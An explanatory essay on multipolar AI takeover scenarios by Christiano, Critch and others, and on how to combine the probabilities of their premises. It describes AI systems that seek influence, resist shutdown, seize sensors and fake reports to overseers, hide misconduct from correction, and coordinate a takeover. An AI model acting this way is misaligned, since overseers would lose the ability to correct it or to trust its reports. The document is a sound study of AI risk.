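# How probable are multipolar AI failure stories? Their premises and how to combine them

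## The failure stories and their four premises

A multipolar AI failure story describes how humanity could lose control of its future to many artificial intelligence (AI) systems with many owners, without any one system or group seizing power. The best-known examples, from 2019 and 2021, were offered as alternatives to an older and more familiar story in which a single machine becomes far more intelligent than its makers and quickly overpowers everyone else. In the multipolar versions, companies, governments and private users each adopt AI for reasons that seem sensible at the time, and people realize late, or never fully realize, that they no longer control the outcome.

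Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its owners want, and misalignment is any departure from that. Misalignment arises because developers shape a modern system's goals indirectly. They choose a measure of success, and an automatic training procedure adjusts the system until it scores well. Outer misalignment occurs when the measure is a poor stand-in for what people want. Inner misalignment occurs when the system learns some other goal that happened to earn good scores in training.

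Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. A slow takeoff lasts years and has no sudden jump. A world is multipolar when several actors or AI systems hold comparable power, and unipolar when one holds decisive power. The usual route to a unipolar world is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else.

*The polarity problem draft* uses a thought experiment to show why polarity might matter. Suppose each new superintelligent system has a ten per cent chance of sharing humanity's values. If one system defeats all the others, humanity's future depends on whether that system is among the friendly ten per cent. If a large population of systems coexists, about a tenth of them will almost certainly be friendly. This calculation works only if the systems' values vary independently, and a friendly tenth might still be unable to protect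 anyone.

"Failure" also needs a definition, because the stories do not all end the same way and a probability for one ending does not apply to the others. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes between human extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment. Permanent disempowerment means that humanity loses meaningful influence over its long-term course and any realistic way of regaining it, possibly while people remain alive and prosperous.

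### Christiano's stories

*What failure looks like* (Paul Christiano, 2019) argues that AI failure will probably look different from the stereotype of a malicious machine that surprises its creators. It describes the alternative in two parts.

Part I is about the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. A police force can count reported crimes more easily than it can establish whether it is preventing crime. A campaign can test which messages win votes for a candidate, but a voter can't test whether electing her will lead to the kind of society he wants. Machine learning widens this gap because a trained system can try a huge number of strategies and keep whichever ones improve a measured score. As such systems take over more of society's work, the measures stop tracking the things they once stood for. Law enforcement reduces complaints by suppressing them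 and hiding its failures. Corporate profits increasingly come from manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Investors still own shares, but their advisers manipulate them into believing that their money has some effect on the world.

For a while people notice these problems and patch them. Then the patching becomes too complicated for human reasoning, and that work also passes to systems that learn by trial and error to do well on some measure. A few states may slow AI down sharply, but they would fall behind economically and militarily. Christiano, who calls this ending "going out with a whimper", doubts there would be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because people really would be getting richer for some time.

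Part II adds systems that seek influence for themselves. Training searches through a vast number of possible behaviours and keeps those that score well. An influence-seeking system would score well too, because doing the job properly is a good way to gain influence, so developers could not distinguish it from an honest system by its score alone. Christiano says he does not know how often training would produce such systems. Influence is useful for many different goals, while the intended goal is much more specific, which suggests that they would be common. But training makes small changes to behaviour that already works, so a system might settle on roughly the intended goal before it is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. He finds it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even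 if developers made a concerted effort to prevent it.

At first the influence-seekers are useful and look harmless. Occasionally one fails spectacularly, as when an automated company runs off with the money or a law enforcement system starts seizing resources when someone tries to switch it off. If people handle the small failures well, they may never see a medium-sized one that would justify an expensive response. Eventually society depends so heavily on automation that it could not recover from what Christiano calls a correlated automation failure. A war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack puts some automated systems in conditions their training did not prepare them for, and their failures spread to other systems. The influence-seekers then have more to gain from controlling the aftermath than from cooperating. People could rebuild after an ordinary industrial accident, but here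 they face powerful systems that they probably cannot remove. Christiano also allows for a quiet version, in which military leaders issue an order and nothing happens.

Part II is the model for the influence-seeking story, in which trained systems that try to expand their own influence come to dominate, and people lose control. Part I is closer to a competitive-erosion story, in which competition rewards handing decisions to AI until people no longer steer the outcome.

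In April 2021 Christiano published a longer story related to Part I, set in a society that handles AI more competently than he expected real society to. AI systems run factories and shipping, pick investments and design weapons. Since nobody can follow the designs any more, people judge them by results. Early on, a financial adviser puts a client's savings into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report strong quarterly results with no revenue behind them. Developers respond by retraining the systems with heavy penalties for fraud, adding cameras and auditing the auditors, and these remedies work. Regulators keep up, and states sign treaties that visibly prevent deaths. But each remedy adds more machinery that humans can't understand, and the system as a whole ends up aimed at preventing any report of trouble. Eventually the machines seize the sensors and data centres,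 feed them perfect reports indefinitely, and kill or stop anyone who would interfere. Many people had been frightened long before, but a country that halted its own systems alone would have become militarily irrelevant.

### Critch's Production Web and Flash Economy

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) focuses less on the goals of particular systems than on the larger process they are part of. In his Production Web story, competing technology companies sell software that helps managers make profitable decisions and turns out to do nearly all of a manager's job. Companies that don't automate fall behind, and the most thoroughly automated ones do business fastest with one another. Mostly automated companies in materials, construction, utilities and precision manufacturing eventually form a web that can run without outside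 input. Within a few years, these companies employ almost no people, having paid their workers generously to leave.

Each company in the web is roughly maximising production, but its actual objective is whatever its training happened to instil during the early boom, and nobody can decipher it. Antitrust law doesn't restrain the companies, because American-style policy is based on harm to consumers, and consumers are benefiting from very cheap goods. Regulators lose track of the companies once they stop using human-managed banks. By the time people are sure that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, the facilities are too well defended and too essential to basic needs for anyone to shut them down. Farmland, drinking water and finally oxygen run out.

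Critch then retells the story with different details. In one variant, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate instead of being bypassed, and governments demand detailed reports on what the companies are doing; some countries loosen their rules to attract the companies, their economies boom, and stricter countries either follow or become less important. The ending stays the same. Critch calls this kind of process a robust agent-agnostic process. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant, where the others carry on if one walker is distracted, no matter who is in front. If competition to produce is such a process, aligning or closing down one company will not stop it. The retellings illustrate the idea but are weak evidence for it, because Critch chose the ending each time.

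The Flash Economy compresses the plot into little more than a year. A company releases free software for automated bargaining, and programmers use it to build decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), programs that find, negotiate and execute business deals on their own. Dozens of DAOs exist by day 60, and by day 150 they have arrangements with almost every major company. By the end of the first year they are building 100,000 free houses a day. Early in the second year, three of them begin covering the planet with factories that build more factories, and they agree to divide the Earth and the space above it into three sectors to avoid fighting. People then run out of the same resources as in the slower story. Critch thinks such factories might be more likely under multipolar than unipolar conditions, because competition selects for whatever produces fastest.

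### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest recent statement of the competitive-erosion story. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests as well as they do partly because of voting and consumer choice, but mostly because they cannot run without human work and thought. Pay for labour has made up around 60 per cent of the United States' economic output for over a century, and consumers, who mostly spend what they earn, account for about 70 per cent of its spending. Once AI does the work more cheaply, firms that insist on close human oversight lose to firms that do not, and income stops flowing mainly to workers. A state that relies on taxes from AI profits then has less reason to listen to its citizens, much as states that rely on oil revenue do now. One institution cannot easily rescue another. If the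 state redistributes the proceeds of automation, people come to depend on it just as their influence over it weakens, while companies can use their new wealth to shape both policy and public opinion. The process ends with people unable to command resources or influence outcomes in any meaningful way, and perhaps unable to feed themselves.

No system in this account has to seek power. Each may do exactly what its immediate instructions require while civilisation as a whole drifts away from human interests, so Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough. (They also use "alignment" more broadly, for how well an economy or a state satisfies what people want.) Later taxonomies put such outcomes in a separate category. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes gradual loss of control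 as unintentional and multi-agent, with no single defining event, and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) groups the scenario with other accounts in which people lose control through their dealings with AI.

The argument rests on incentives and historical parallels, and critics have attacked it for this. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse. He expects societies under this much strain to produce strikes, political movements and open conflict, any of which might slow or reverse the process, so he thinks the scenario is unlikely to unfold as described. His objection is somewhat too strong, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and they answer that the pressures on each institution spill over into the others. However, they only give reasons why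 resistance might fail and do not show that it would.

### How Clarke and Martin sort the stories

Clarke and Martin (2021) found in *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios* that three variables are enough to tell the stories of that period apart. The first is speed, meaning whether AI capabilities jump suddenly, much faster than past progress would suggest. The second is whether a single AI system takes over or many do. The third is alignment, meaning which unwanted goals the systems pursue and whether the misalignment is outer or inner. Their comparison includes the single-superintelligence story, which they call "brain in a box". It also includes a story by Daniel Kokotajlo in which AI spreads gradually through the economy until one system buys enough computing power to surpass its rivals and gain a decisive strategic advantage.

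| Story | Speed | Systems that take over | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box | Fast | One | Outer or inner |
| Flash Economy | Fast | Many | Outer |
| *What failure looks like*, Part I | Slow | Many | Outer |
| Christiano's 2021 story | Slow | Many | Outer |
| Production Web | Slow | Many | Outer |
| *What failure looks like*, Part II | Slow | Many | Inner |
| Kokotajlo's story | Slow | One | Outer or inner |

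The table has fast stories with many dominant systems and a slow story with one, so speed and the number of dominant systems vary separately. Clarke and Martin also notice a trade-off among the slow stories. The cruder the goal that training instils, the sooner people lose the ability to recover and the worse the ending. Systems that pursue raw production, as in the Production Web, would leave no one alive, while systems trained on a rich set of human judgements, as in Part I, might well leave some people alone. But crude goals also cause more accidents, and more visible ones, along the way. An author who tells a grimmer story therefore has to assume stronger competitive pressure to explain why nobody acts on these warnings.

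### Four premises

Four premises summarise the setting that most of the multipolar stories share. The list does not come from any one author.

- Many owners: many separate companies, states or people control the advanced AI systems.
- Independent goals: the AI systems have no common goal or joint plan.
- Weak regulation: no public authority or agreement effectively limits the deployment of dangerous systems.
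- Slow takeoff: the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI takes years, without a sudden jump.

The number of owners can differ from the number of systems, since one company could run a million copies of a program, and a thousand companies could all rent the same one. The word "effectively" matters in the premise about regulation, because Christiano's 2021 story has many rules, inspectors and treaties, yet people still lose control. Having independent goals is also different from being misaligned. Ten systems can each serve a different owner faithfully and have no goal in common, or they can all depart from their owners' wishes in the same way. Clarke and Martin mention cooperation and conflict between systems as a further variable, but leave open how it would change the stories.

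The premises are not obviously separate, either. Christiano says his picture assumes fairly broad deployment of AI, which becomes less likely as takeoff gets faster. He thinks that with a fast enough takeoff, the same basic problems would play out inside one AI laboratory, so in his view the number of owners depends partly on speed. Not every story needs all four premises, as the fast-moving Flash Economy shows.

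Christiano warns that "any precise vision for catastrophe will necessarily be highly unlikely", but he regards the general danger as serious. Sienicki and Sienicki decline to estimate the probability of extinction, and argue that multiplying the same risk factors for every scenario would obscure the differences between the ways things could go wrong. Anyone who wants a probability for the multipolar stories has to start with premises like these four, none of them certain, and work out how likely they are to all be true.

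## Which premises each story needs

The estimate for a story should include a premise only if the story depends on it. The test is whether people would still lose control in the way the story describes if the premise were false. If they wouldn't, the story needs the premise. If they would, but the loss would be less likely or less severe, the premise adds to the danger. If the danger would stay about the same or grow, the story doesn't need the premise.

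The table below applies this test to Christiano's three stories, three of Critch's, and gradual disempowerment. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* includes one story, the Flash War, about armies rather than companies. Two countries build AI systems to monitor each other's arsenals and program them to answer any perceived attack with all-out annihilation. One system malfunctions, and the war kills everyone. In a second version, people make the final decision, but each country has publicly ordered them to retaliate, so a false alarm has the same result.

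| Story | Many owners | Independent goals | Weak regulation | Slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's Part I (2019) | Makes it worse: a state that slows down alone falls behind its rivals | Not needed: poor measures mislead people whether or not the systems share a plan | Needed: restrictions must eventually stop working | Not needed: the same problem could arise inside one laboratory |
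| Christiano's Part II (2019) | Makes it worse: a messy, distributed economy gives influence-seekers more openings | Not needed: the systems have to fail together | Needed: nobody removes the influence-seekers in time | Not needed: speed adds to the danger |
| Christiano's 2021 story | Makes it worse: rivalry with China rules out a pause, though prosperity also discourages one | Not needed: the systems all end up protecting clean reports | Needed, but only in the sense that elaborate rules fail | Not needed: a faster takeoff would be scarier |
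| Production Web | Needed: companies drop oversight to keep up with one another | Needed: companies with a joint plan could agree to slow down | Needed: regulators lose track of the companies | Not needed: the Flash Economy reaches the same end in little more than a year |
| Flash Economy | Makes it worse: one actor could build the factories, but competition favours speed | Not needed: three DAOs agree to divide the Earth | Needed: governments react too slowly | Not needed: the takeoff is fast |
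| Flash War | Needed: there must be two hostile countries | Needed: each system serves one side against the other | Needed: no treaty bans automatic retaliation | Not needed: a slower war leaves more time for peacemaking |
| Gradual disempowerment | Needed: competition punishes firms that keep people in charge | Needed: systems with a joint plan could hold back together | Needed: the state stops protecting people's influence | Needed: people lose wages and political influence over years |

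Some of these entries are debatable. Critch is sure that a single agency could also cover the Earth with factories, so the premise of many owners counts as making the Flash Economy worse, not as necessary to it. A reader who thinks the story is about competition might still call the premise necessary. "Many" is also loose, since two countries are enough for the Flash War.

The column on owners separates Christiano from Critch fairly well. Christiano thinks influence-seeking is a concern whether the dangerous reasoning happens inside one computer or across a whole economy. More owners give influence-seeking more room to spread, and rivalry makes it harder to stop. In Critch's Production Web and in gradual disempowerment, rivalry causes the loss of control, because each firm gives up oversight when its competitors do.

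### Slow takeoff

Only gradual disempowerment needs a slow takeoff. Critch divides his stories into slow and fast ones but asks readers not to focus on speed, because he thinks the same competitive process can run at either pace. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano calls fast takeoff a key risk factor but says he is scared even if people have several years.

Christiano explained in the comments why he set the story in a slow takeoff. Wei Dai, a writer on AI risk, had suggested several other scenarios, including one in which computing hardware accumulates before researchers find the last missing piece of general AI, so capabilities then jump. Christiano replied that this was one of many factors that could make the risk worse, along with war and people being "asleep at the wheel". He had described failure under something close to business as usual so that readers could separate objections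 to the existence of any risk from objections to these aggravating factors. Slow takeoff is therefore closer to a concession than a requirement, because he grants people conditions that favour human control and argues that they might still lose it.

The longer story he published in 2021, *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, supports the same conclusion. Christiano guesses that 3 to 30 years will separate a "kind-of-weird" world from the singularity, the point at which AI progress goes completely beyond human understanding. He centres the story on the 3-year case, which feels a bit fast to him. He thinks a much faster takeoff would be much scarier and a much slower one significantly less scary, mainly because people would have time to solve the problems. Multiplying his risk estimate by the probability of a slow takeoff would therefore leave out the worlds he considers most dangerous.

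### Weak regulation

Every story needs weak regulation, almost by definition, because the catastrophe would not happen if a public authority or a treaty kept dangerous systems out of use. The stories differ in how much regulation they include before it fails.

Christiano's 2021 story needs the most premises. At one point, drones can steal, kidnap and extort without being traceable to a legal person, and every city needs automated defences. Governments respond with rules that make attacks easier to attribute. They add cameras, book-keeping and inventories of everyone who could build a lethal drone, until the expected penalty for hurting people influences the training of every AI system in the world. The rules work, as far as anyone can tell. They also reduce US competitiveness only slightly, because the government can forecast such losses and strongly prefers measures that avoid them.

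People eventually lose the ability to tell whether the rules still work. For a while, AI watchdogs can explain why a particular cargo or factory is a threat, and people act on the warnings. Later, a watchdog trained to look for danger can always produce a frightening story. One auditor reports no problem, while a more sceptical one always reports a problem that it can't demonstrate in terms people understand. Christiano doubts that real societies would be even this competent and united. He thinks a family of stories in which fraud and theft by AI systems overwhelm the mechanisms for correcting them much earlier is likely.

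Governments do less in Critch's stories. In one version of the Production Web, some people ask officials to shut the companies down, but governments find that this would mean civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. In the Flash Economy, the DAOs give homeowners free cars and yachts to discourage opposition, and governments respond more slowly than they would to a pandemic because the DAOs appear to be doing good. In the Flash War, governments themselves deploy the dangerous systems, so domestic regulation would not help much.

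The probability of this premise is therefore the chance that whatever rules exist will fail, which depends heavily on how capable and misaligned the AI systems are.

### Independent goals

The premise of independent goals covers only independence between systems, but the stories combine it in different ways with independence from owners.

In Christiano's stories the systems depart from their owners' wishes, and people would be safer if the systems failed separately. Christiano argued in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, that one misbehaving system in a world full of AI systems is not usually a problem, because others would oppose it or help people to correct it. The danger is that all of the most capable systems have the same fault. Even then, it makes sense for each system to attempt a takeover only if it expects the others to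 join in, much as in a human revolt or coup.

This gives two possible equilibria, situations in which no system gains by changing its behaviour alone. In one, people are basically in control, and each system behaves because it expects the others to crush a rebellion. In the other, people have lost control and the systems no longer deter one another. A war could move the world from human control to rebellion by making bad behaviour harder to notice and correct. A cascade could do the same, as each system that defects makes success look more likely to the rest. Human control is less stable when the systems could more easily win together.

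The systems don't need a common goal or a plan for this. Each could gain from joining in even if their goals were entirely different, so their behaviour can be strongly correlated even when their goals are independent. The 2021 story has even less independence, because the systems all end up preventing reports of trouble. Christiano has said that every machine in it is misaligned, and that it is not about helpful machines whose interactions go wrong.

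Critch's Production Web is much closer to that kind of story. Each company's systems follow instructions well enough to stay in use, and the harm comes from rivalry between companies. In the Flash War, each system could be entirely loyal to its own country, and in gradual disempowerment, each may do exactly what its owner asks. The Flash Economy is a mixture, since the DAOs are no longer under human control but can still negotiate a border with one another.

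Cooperation between AI systems could also end the multipolar world. Wei Dai suggested that AI systems might avoid the difficulties humans have in coordinating by merging their goals and becoming copies of each other. A country that let its AI-managed companies do this to gain an edge over other countries might end up with one AI running its whole economy, and that AI might eventually gain a decisive advantage over the rest of humanity.

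A probability for "independent goals" is hard to interpret unless we know which kind of independence it refers to. Christiano's stories become more probable if systems are likely to ignore their owners, but less probable if systems are likely to act separately from one another. The second kind of independence makes Critch's Production Web and Flash War more probable.

### Martin's trade-off

Dropping one premise from a story often means strengthening another, as Martin pointed out in a follow-up to his work with Clarke. In a fast story, nobody has time to react once the dangerous system is running, so there is no need to explain why society kept using it. A slow story needs a reason why people keep deploying misaligned systems for years, patching them and sometimes living through small disasters. The usual assumptions are strong competitive pressure and a poor response to the warnings.

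Fast stories have to assume more capable AI systems than slow stories do. If a single new system provokes opposition immediately, it must defeat everyone while starting with almost nothing, probably by manipulating people or breaking into others' infrastructure. In the slow stories, the systems already run factories, drones and financial accounts when the conflict begins, so they can win with less ability. In Part I of *What failure looks like*, people keep handing power to the systems, so the systems hardly need any ability to seize it.

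Slow stories also depend on how well short-term fixes work. If developers could always correct misbehaviour as it appeared, there would be no disaster. If they never could, accidents would pile up and might persuade people to stop. Martin thinks the dangerous case is in between, where fixes work well enough to build confidence and then fail once the systems become more capable. Fast stories don't need this assumption. In the Flash Economy, fixes might be easy, but there is no time to apply them.

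Slow stories also differ in how hard alignment is in them. The people in Christiano's 2021 story are more careful than those in the Production Web, so they would fail only if alignment were harder. Christiano says he made alignment somewhat harder, society more competent and the outcome worse than he expects, and he guessed that the story lies at about the 10th to 20th percentile on each of these scales.

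Martin compares AI with nuclear weapons and fossil fuels to judge how strong competitive pressure might be. The United States and the Soviet Union did not use nuclear weapons every time they offered a temporary advantage, because the consequences would have been quick and disastrous for both. The world kept industrialising after plausible evidence of climate change appeared in the 1960s, because the benefits came first and the damage was delayed and spread across everyone. Slow stories are easier to believe if AI resembles fossil fuels in these respects. If an early disaster made the danger obvious, and the actor that deployed the system could expect to suffer most of the harm, governments would have a strong reason to hold back.

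### Conditions missing from the list

The list of four premises omits misalignment. Christiano presents the problems in *What failure looks like* as the most important ones if developers fail to solve alignment, and his estimates depend heavily on that condition. In Filan and Christiano (2021), a podcast interview, he guessed that the failure to align AI makes the future 10 or 20 per cent worse in expectation, an average that includes cases where alignment succeeds. If he learned that people had definitely failed at alignment in the worst way, he would expect a loss close to 100 per cent.

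People must also fail to correct the systems after early warnings. In Christiano's example of how correction might go wrong, an AI system disables a server to hide its mistakes, and developers train it not to do so again. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the system during training, could teach it either to behave honestly or to avoid only the misconduct that people are likely to detect. In the second case, repeated correction teaches systems that small rebellions fail and that only a very large one is worth attempting. Christiano said he did not know which result was more likely, but he expected experiments to give clear evidence in advance if the problem was real.

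Having many owners makes bargaining necessary but doesn't guarantee that it fails, so failure to bargain is a separate premise. Company boards or governments may all prefer a slower and safer pace, yet fail to reach an agreement they all trust. Critch said he had thought this was the obvious reading of his stories, and accepted that he should have made it clearer.

The loss of control also has to be irreversible. In Part II people probably can't remove the influence-seekers, and in the Production Web they can't shut down the factories. Otherwise, a story with many owners, poor rules and badly behaved machines could end with people regaining control after serious damage.

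### Would aligned companies ruin their shareholders?

Critch's essay led to an exchange with Christiano about whether the Production Web is a story about competition. Christiano asked why a company that served its shareholders would pursue production for its own sake. An aligned company would automate, trade and invest as efficiently as its rivals, but would eventually use the proceeds for its shareholders, who need food and air. If oxygen became scarce, an aligned system should work as hard to secure it as other systems work to build factories. Christiano argued that competition gives companies a reason to produce and invest a great deal, but doesn't determine what society does with the results.

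Critch answered by describing how boards might gradually give up oversight. At first the board meets regularly with an automated chief executive and corrects it. The meetings slow the company, so the board tells the system to act without them. Even if the system warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they don't reach an agreement; Critch names antitrust law as one obstacle. By the time food and oxygen run short, the concessions each board accepted have taken the companies far from human interests.

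Critch sees alignment as a matter of degree and considers it unsafe to treat a nearly aligned system as perfectly aligned. He points out that 1 multiplied by itself a million times is still 1, while doing the same with 0.9999 gives practically zero. The comparison shows how small departures from perfect alignment could add up, but it assumes that they compound and that nothing corrects them.

Christiano replied that Critch's automated executive is misaligned, since it keeps the board content from day to day while drifting away from what the board wants, and behaves well only under frequent checks. He considers this a central example of what alignment research is meant to prevent. His reply is convincing about the logic of the story. Competition explains why boards want fewer meetings, but a fully aligned system would keep serving them without meetings. Critch's story therefore also needs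 two other premises: that alignment is imperfect, and that bargaining fails, because boards that could make a reliable agreement would keep the meetings.

They also disagreed about how much a company gains by neglecting people. Christiano thinks the advantage is very small. In his example, the average saver invests 99 per cent of their income and one person invests 95 per cent. By the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, he says, that person's share of the world has fallen by about half. (If wealth grows in proportion to the savings rate, the fall is closer to a third, which helps his case.) He expects that keeping people safe and at their present standard of living would take a small share of a much larger economy's output.

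Critch accepts that the long-run cost of supporting people is tiny, but he expects small early advantages to accumulate. He imagines two cultures that both want to preserve human values. A subculture in one of them starts to value efficiency above everything else and makes that culture more productive, in steps too small to alarm regulators. The rival culture eventually feels threatened and copies it. Christiano asks why people who want power for its own sake would outgrow people who care about human flourishing but also invest to gain influence. He also doubts that the efficiency-minded parts of rival cultures would cooperate especially well, since an American manufacturer that freely shared its methods with Chinese competitors would lose business. Critch suggests that two monopolies might charge each other lower prices if both gained, but companies that cared about people could make the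 same deal.

Carl Shulman, a researcher who joined the discussion, questioned whether bargaining would fail. A few great powers hold much of the world's wealth, and they have regulated companies and invaded small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction. Honest AI advisers would tell leaders that an uncontrolled race would kill them too. These governments are few enough to negotiate, and they could give up a lot while staying ahead of smaller rivals. Shulman thought reasonably good alignment between each system and its owner would remove most of the risk, but he allowed that this could change if AI let small firms or countries match the great powers.

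Another participant described a version of the Flash War that needs very little misalignment. Leaders hand military decisions to loyal AI systems that they wrongly believe are good at bargaining. The systems make hair-trigger threats in good faith, a crisis triggers those threats, and the war moves too fast for the leaders to intervene. Shulman replied that systems powerful enough to be given this authority should be able to forecast the danger. That may be true, but leaders have trusted overconfident military organisations before, and a system that is excellent at many tasks can still be poor at this one. This version replaces the premise of misalignment with one of incompetence, but it still requires bargaining to fail.

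Critch's and Christiano's views ended up closer than they began. Rohin Shah, who summarised the Production Web and Christiano's 2021 story for an alignment research newsletter, thought both stories relied on failures of coordination as well as alignment. He said the stories would no longer seem very plausible if people eliminated either kind of failure or made it much less severe, and Critch agreed.

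### Necessary conditions and aggravating factors

Christiano's FAR.AI talk gives a reason not to treat a list of factors as a list of requirements. When an audience member objected to his claim that people would understand less and less of an automated world, Christiano agreed that people would have a better chance of understanding AI systems if there were fewer systems and more human work went into each. But he added that "you could cut out actually almost every single thing I say" and some risk would remain, because each factor only made the situation a little worse.

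This is a modest claim, since even a very small remaining risk would satisfy it. It also has an exception. Christiano expects AI systems to become capable of taking over collectively even in his optimistic futures, where they don't want to. The talk's central question is whether the systems that run factories, guard infrastructure and monitor other AI all come to want to disempower people. His catastrophe scenario depends much more on that shared misalignment than on the number of owners or the speed of takeoff.

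The only conditions strictly necessary in all seven stories are that efforts to control the systems fail and that people can't recover afterwards. Both follow almost directly from what "permanent loss of control" means. Misalignment between systems and their owners is necessary for Christiano's three stories and, on the reading that Critch accepted, for the Production Web. A malfunction or bad judgment can take its place in the Flash War, as can institutions that stop needing people in gradual disempowerment. Many owners and independent goals are necessary in stories where rivalry causes the harm. In the others, their effects range from making the harm worse to protecting against it. Slow takeoff is necessary only for gradual disempowerment, the only one of the seven that needs all four premises on the list.

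## How to calculate the joint probability

Gradual disempowerment can happen only if all four premises are true. The joint probability is the chance that they all are. A marginal probability is the chance that one premise is true, considered by itself. The four marginal probabilities don't determine the joint probability, because the truth of one premise can make another more or less likely.

### Conjunctive and correlated premises

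A story is conjunctive if it requires all of its premises, whether or not they are correlated. Premises are correlated if learning that one is true changes the probability of another. An outdoor wedding that needs a dry Saturday and a healthy photographer is conjunctive, although the weather has almost nothing to do with the photographer's health. A weekend festival that needs both days to be dry is also conjunctive, but its conditions are correlated because dry spells often last several days. If each day has a 50 per cent chance of staying dry, the chance that both do is probably well above the 25 per cent it would be if the days were independent.

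A disjunctive story needs only one of several conditions. A conjunctive disaster can't be more likely than its least likely condition, and a disjunctive one can't be less likely than its most likely condition, according to *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum. The entry treats both models as simplifications, since a disaster might follow from two conditions together or from a third alone.

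Positive correlation between two conditions makes a disaster more likely if it requires both, and less likely if either one is enough. Suppose each condition has a probability of 50 per cent. If they are independent, the chance of both is 25 per cent and the chance of at least one is 75 per cent. If they always occur together, both figures are 50 per cent.

We learn little about how probable a story is from calling it conjunctive. *AI doom is not only disjunctive* points out that anyone can split an event into as many conditions as they like. Ten independent conditions that are each 99 per cent likely still have about a 90 per cent chance of all being true.

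### The chain rule

The chain rule gives the joint probability whether or not the premises are correlated. It starts with the probability of one premise and multiplies it by the probability of each further premise given all the earlier ones. For premises A, B, C and D, with a vertical bar meaning "given":

P(A and B and C and D) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B) × P(D | A and B and C)

Counting possible futures shows why this works. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 equally likely futures have many owners. If 60 per cent of those 500 also have independent goals, 300 are left. If 70 per cent of the 300 have weak regulation, 210 are left, and if 80 per cent of the 210 have a slow takeoff, 168 are left. The joint probability is therefore 168 out of 1,000, or 16.8 per cent. Each percentage applies only to the futures left after the previous step, so it already accounts for any connection between its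 premise and the earlier ones.

Premises are statistically independent if learning whether some of them are true never changes the probability of the others. (This is unrelated to the premise of independent goals.) Each premise's conditional probability then equals its marginal probability, so the chain rule reduces to multiplying the four marginal probabilities. If four independent premises each have a probability of 50 per cent, their joint probability is 6.25 per cent.

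Multiplying the probabilities of the premises is valid when each probability is conditional on the earlier premises being true. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) multiplies six conditional probabilities, of 65, 80, 40, 65, 40 and 95 per cent, to reach about 5 per cent for a catastrophe by 2070. Any of the six numbers can be disputed, but the formula doesn't assume that the premises are independent. The calculation would go wrong if someone estimated the chance of each premise across all possible futures and then multiplied those figures as though they were conditional.

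Sienicki and Sienicki use a two-step version of the rule. They multiply the probability of an AI-mediated catastrophe by the probability of extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent disempowerment given that catastrophe. They note that this doesn't assume independence, but they warn against multiplying the chances of avoiding each ending to get the chance of avoiding all three. A single surviving institution might protect people from more than one of these endings, so the chances could easily be correlated.

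Checking premises in pairs isn't enough to show that they are independent. Suppose A is true if one coin lands heads, B is true if another coin lands heads, and C is true if the two coins land differently. Each premise has a probability of 50 per cent, and knowing whether one is true gives no information about either of the others. But the three can't all be true, so their joint probability is zero, while multiplying the marginals gives 12.5 per cent. If C is instead true when the coins match, the joint probability is 25 per cent. An analyst with four premises therefore has to estimate the probability of each one given that all the earlier ones are true, which is harder than judging them two at a time.

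### Upper and lower bounds

The marginal probabilities alone are enough to put limits on the joint probability, called Fréchet bounds. The four premises can't all be true unless the least likely one is, so the joint probability is at most the smallest marginal. It is at least the sum of the four marginals minus three, or zero if that number is negative.

If each of the four premises has a probability of 80 per cent, the probability that all four are true is between 20 and 80 per cent, depending on how often they fail together. Each premise is false in 20 futures out of 100. If no two are false in the same future, one of them is false in 80 futures and all four are true in the remaining 20, which gives the lower bound. If all four are false in the same 20 futures, they are all true in the other 80.

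| Probability of each premise | Lowest possible joint probability | Joint probability if independent | Highest possible joint probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 6.25% | 50% |
| 80% | 20% | 41% | 80% |
| 90% | 60% | 66% | 90% |
| 95% | 80% | 81% | 95% |

When the premises are nearly certain, the joint probability calculated by assuming independence is close to the lower bound, so correlation can raise it much more than lower it. When each premise has a probability of 50 per cent, the joint probability can fall in such a wide range that the individual probabilities barely constrain it.

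Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, met the same difficulty when they tried to guarantee the reliability of several AI agents working together. The guaranteed minimum probability that all m components work is zero whenever their average reliability is below 1 − 1/m. With four premises the threshold is 75 per cent, so marginal estimates that average less than that can't by themselves rule out a joint probability of zero.

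Analysts are often also unsure how probable each premise is. If each of four premises has a probability between 70 and 90 per cent, multiplication gives a range from 24 to 66 per cent, but without assuming independence the range is from 0 to 90 per cent. Iskandar (2026), in *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models*, develops methods for cases where there is little evidence about either the individual quantities or how they depend on each other. In a worked example, analyses that ignored or simplified dependence gave a narrower range of plausible outcomes. Independence is one possible assumption among many in Iskandar's framework, so an analyst needs a reason to choose it.

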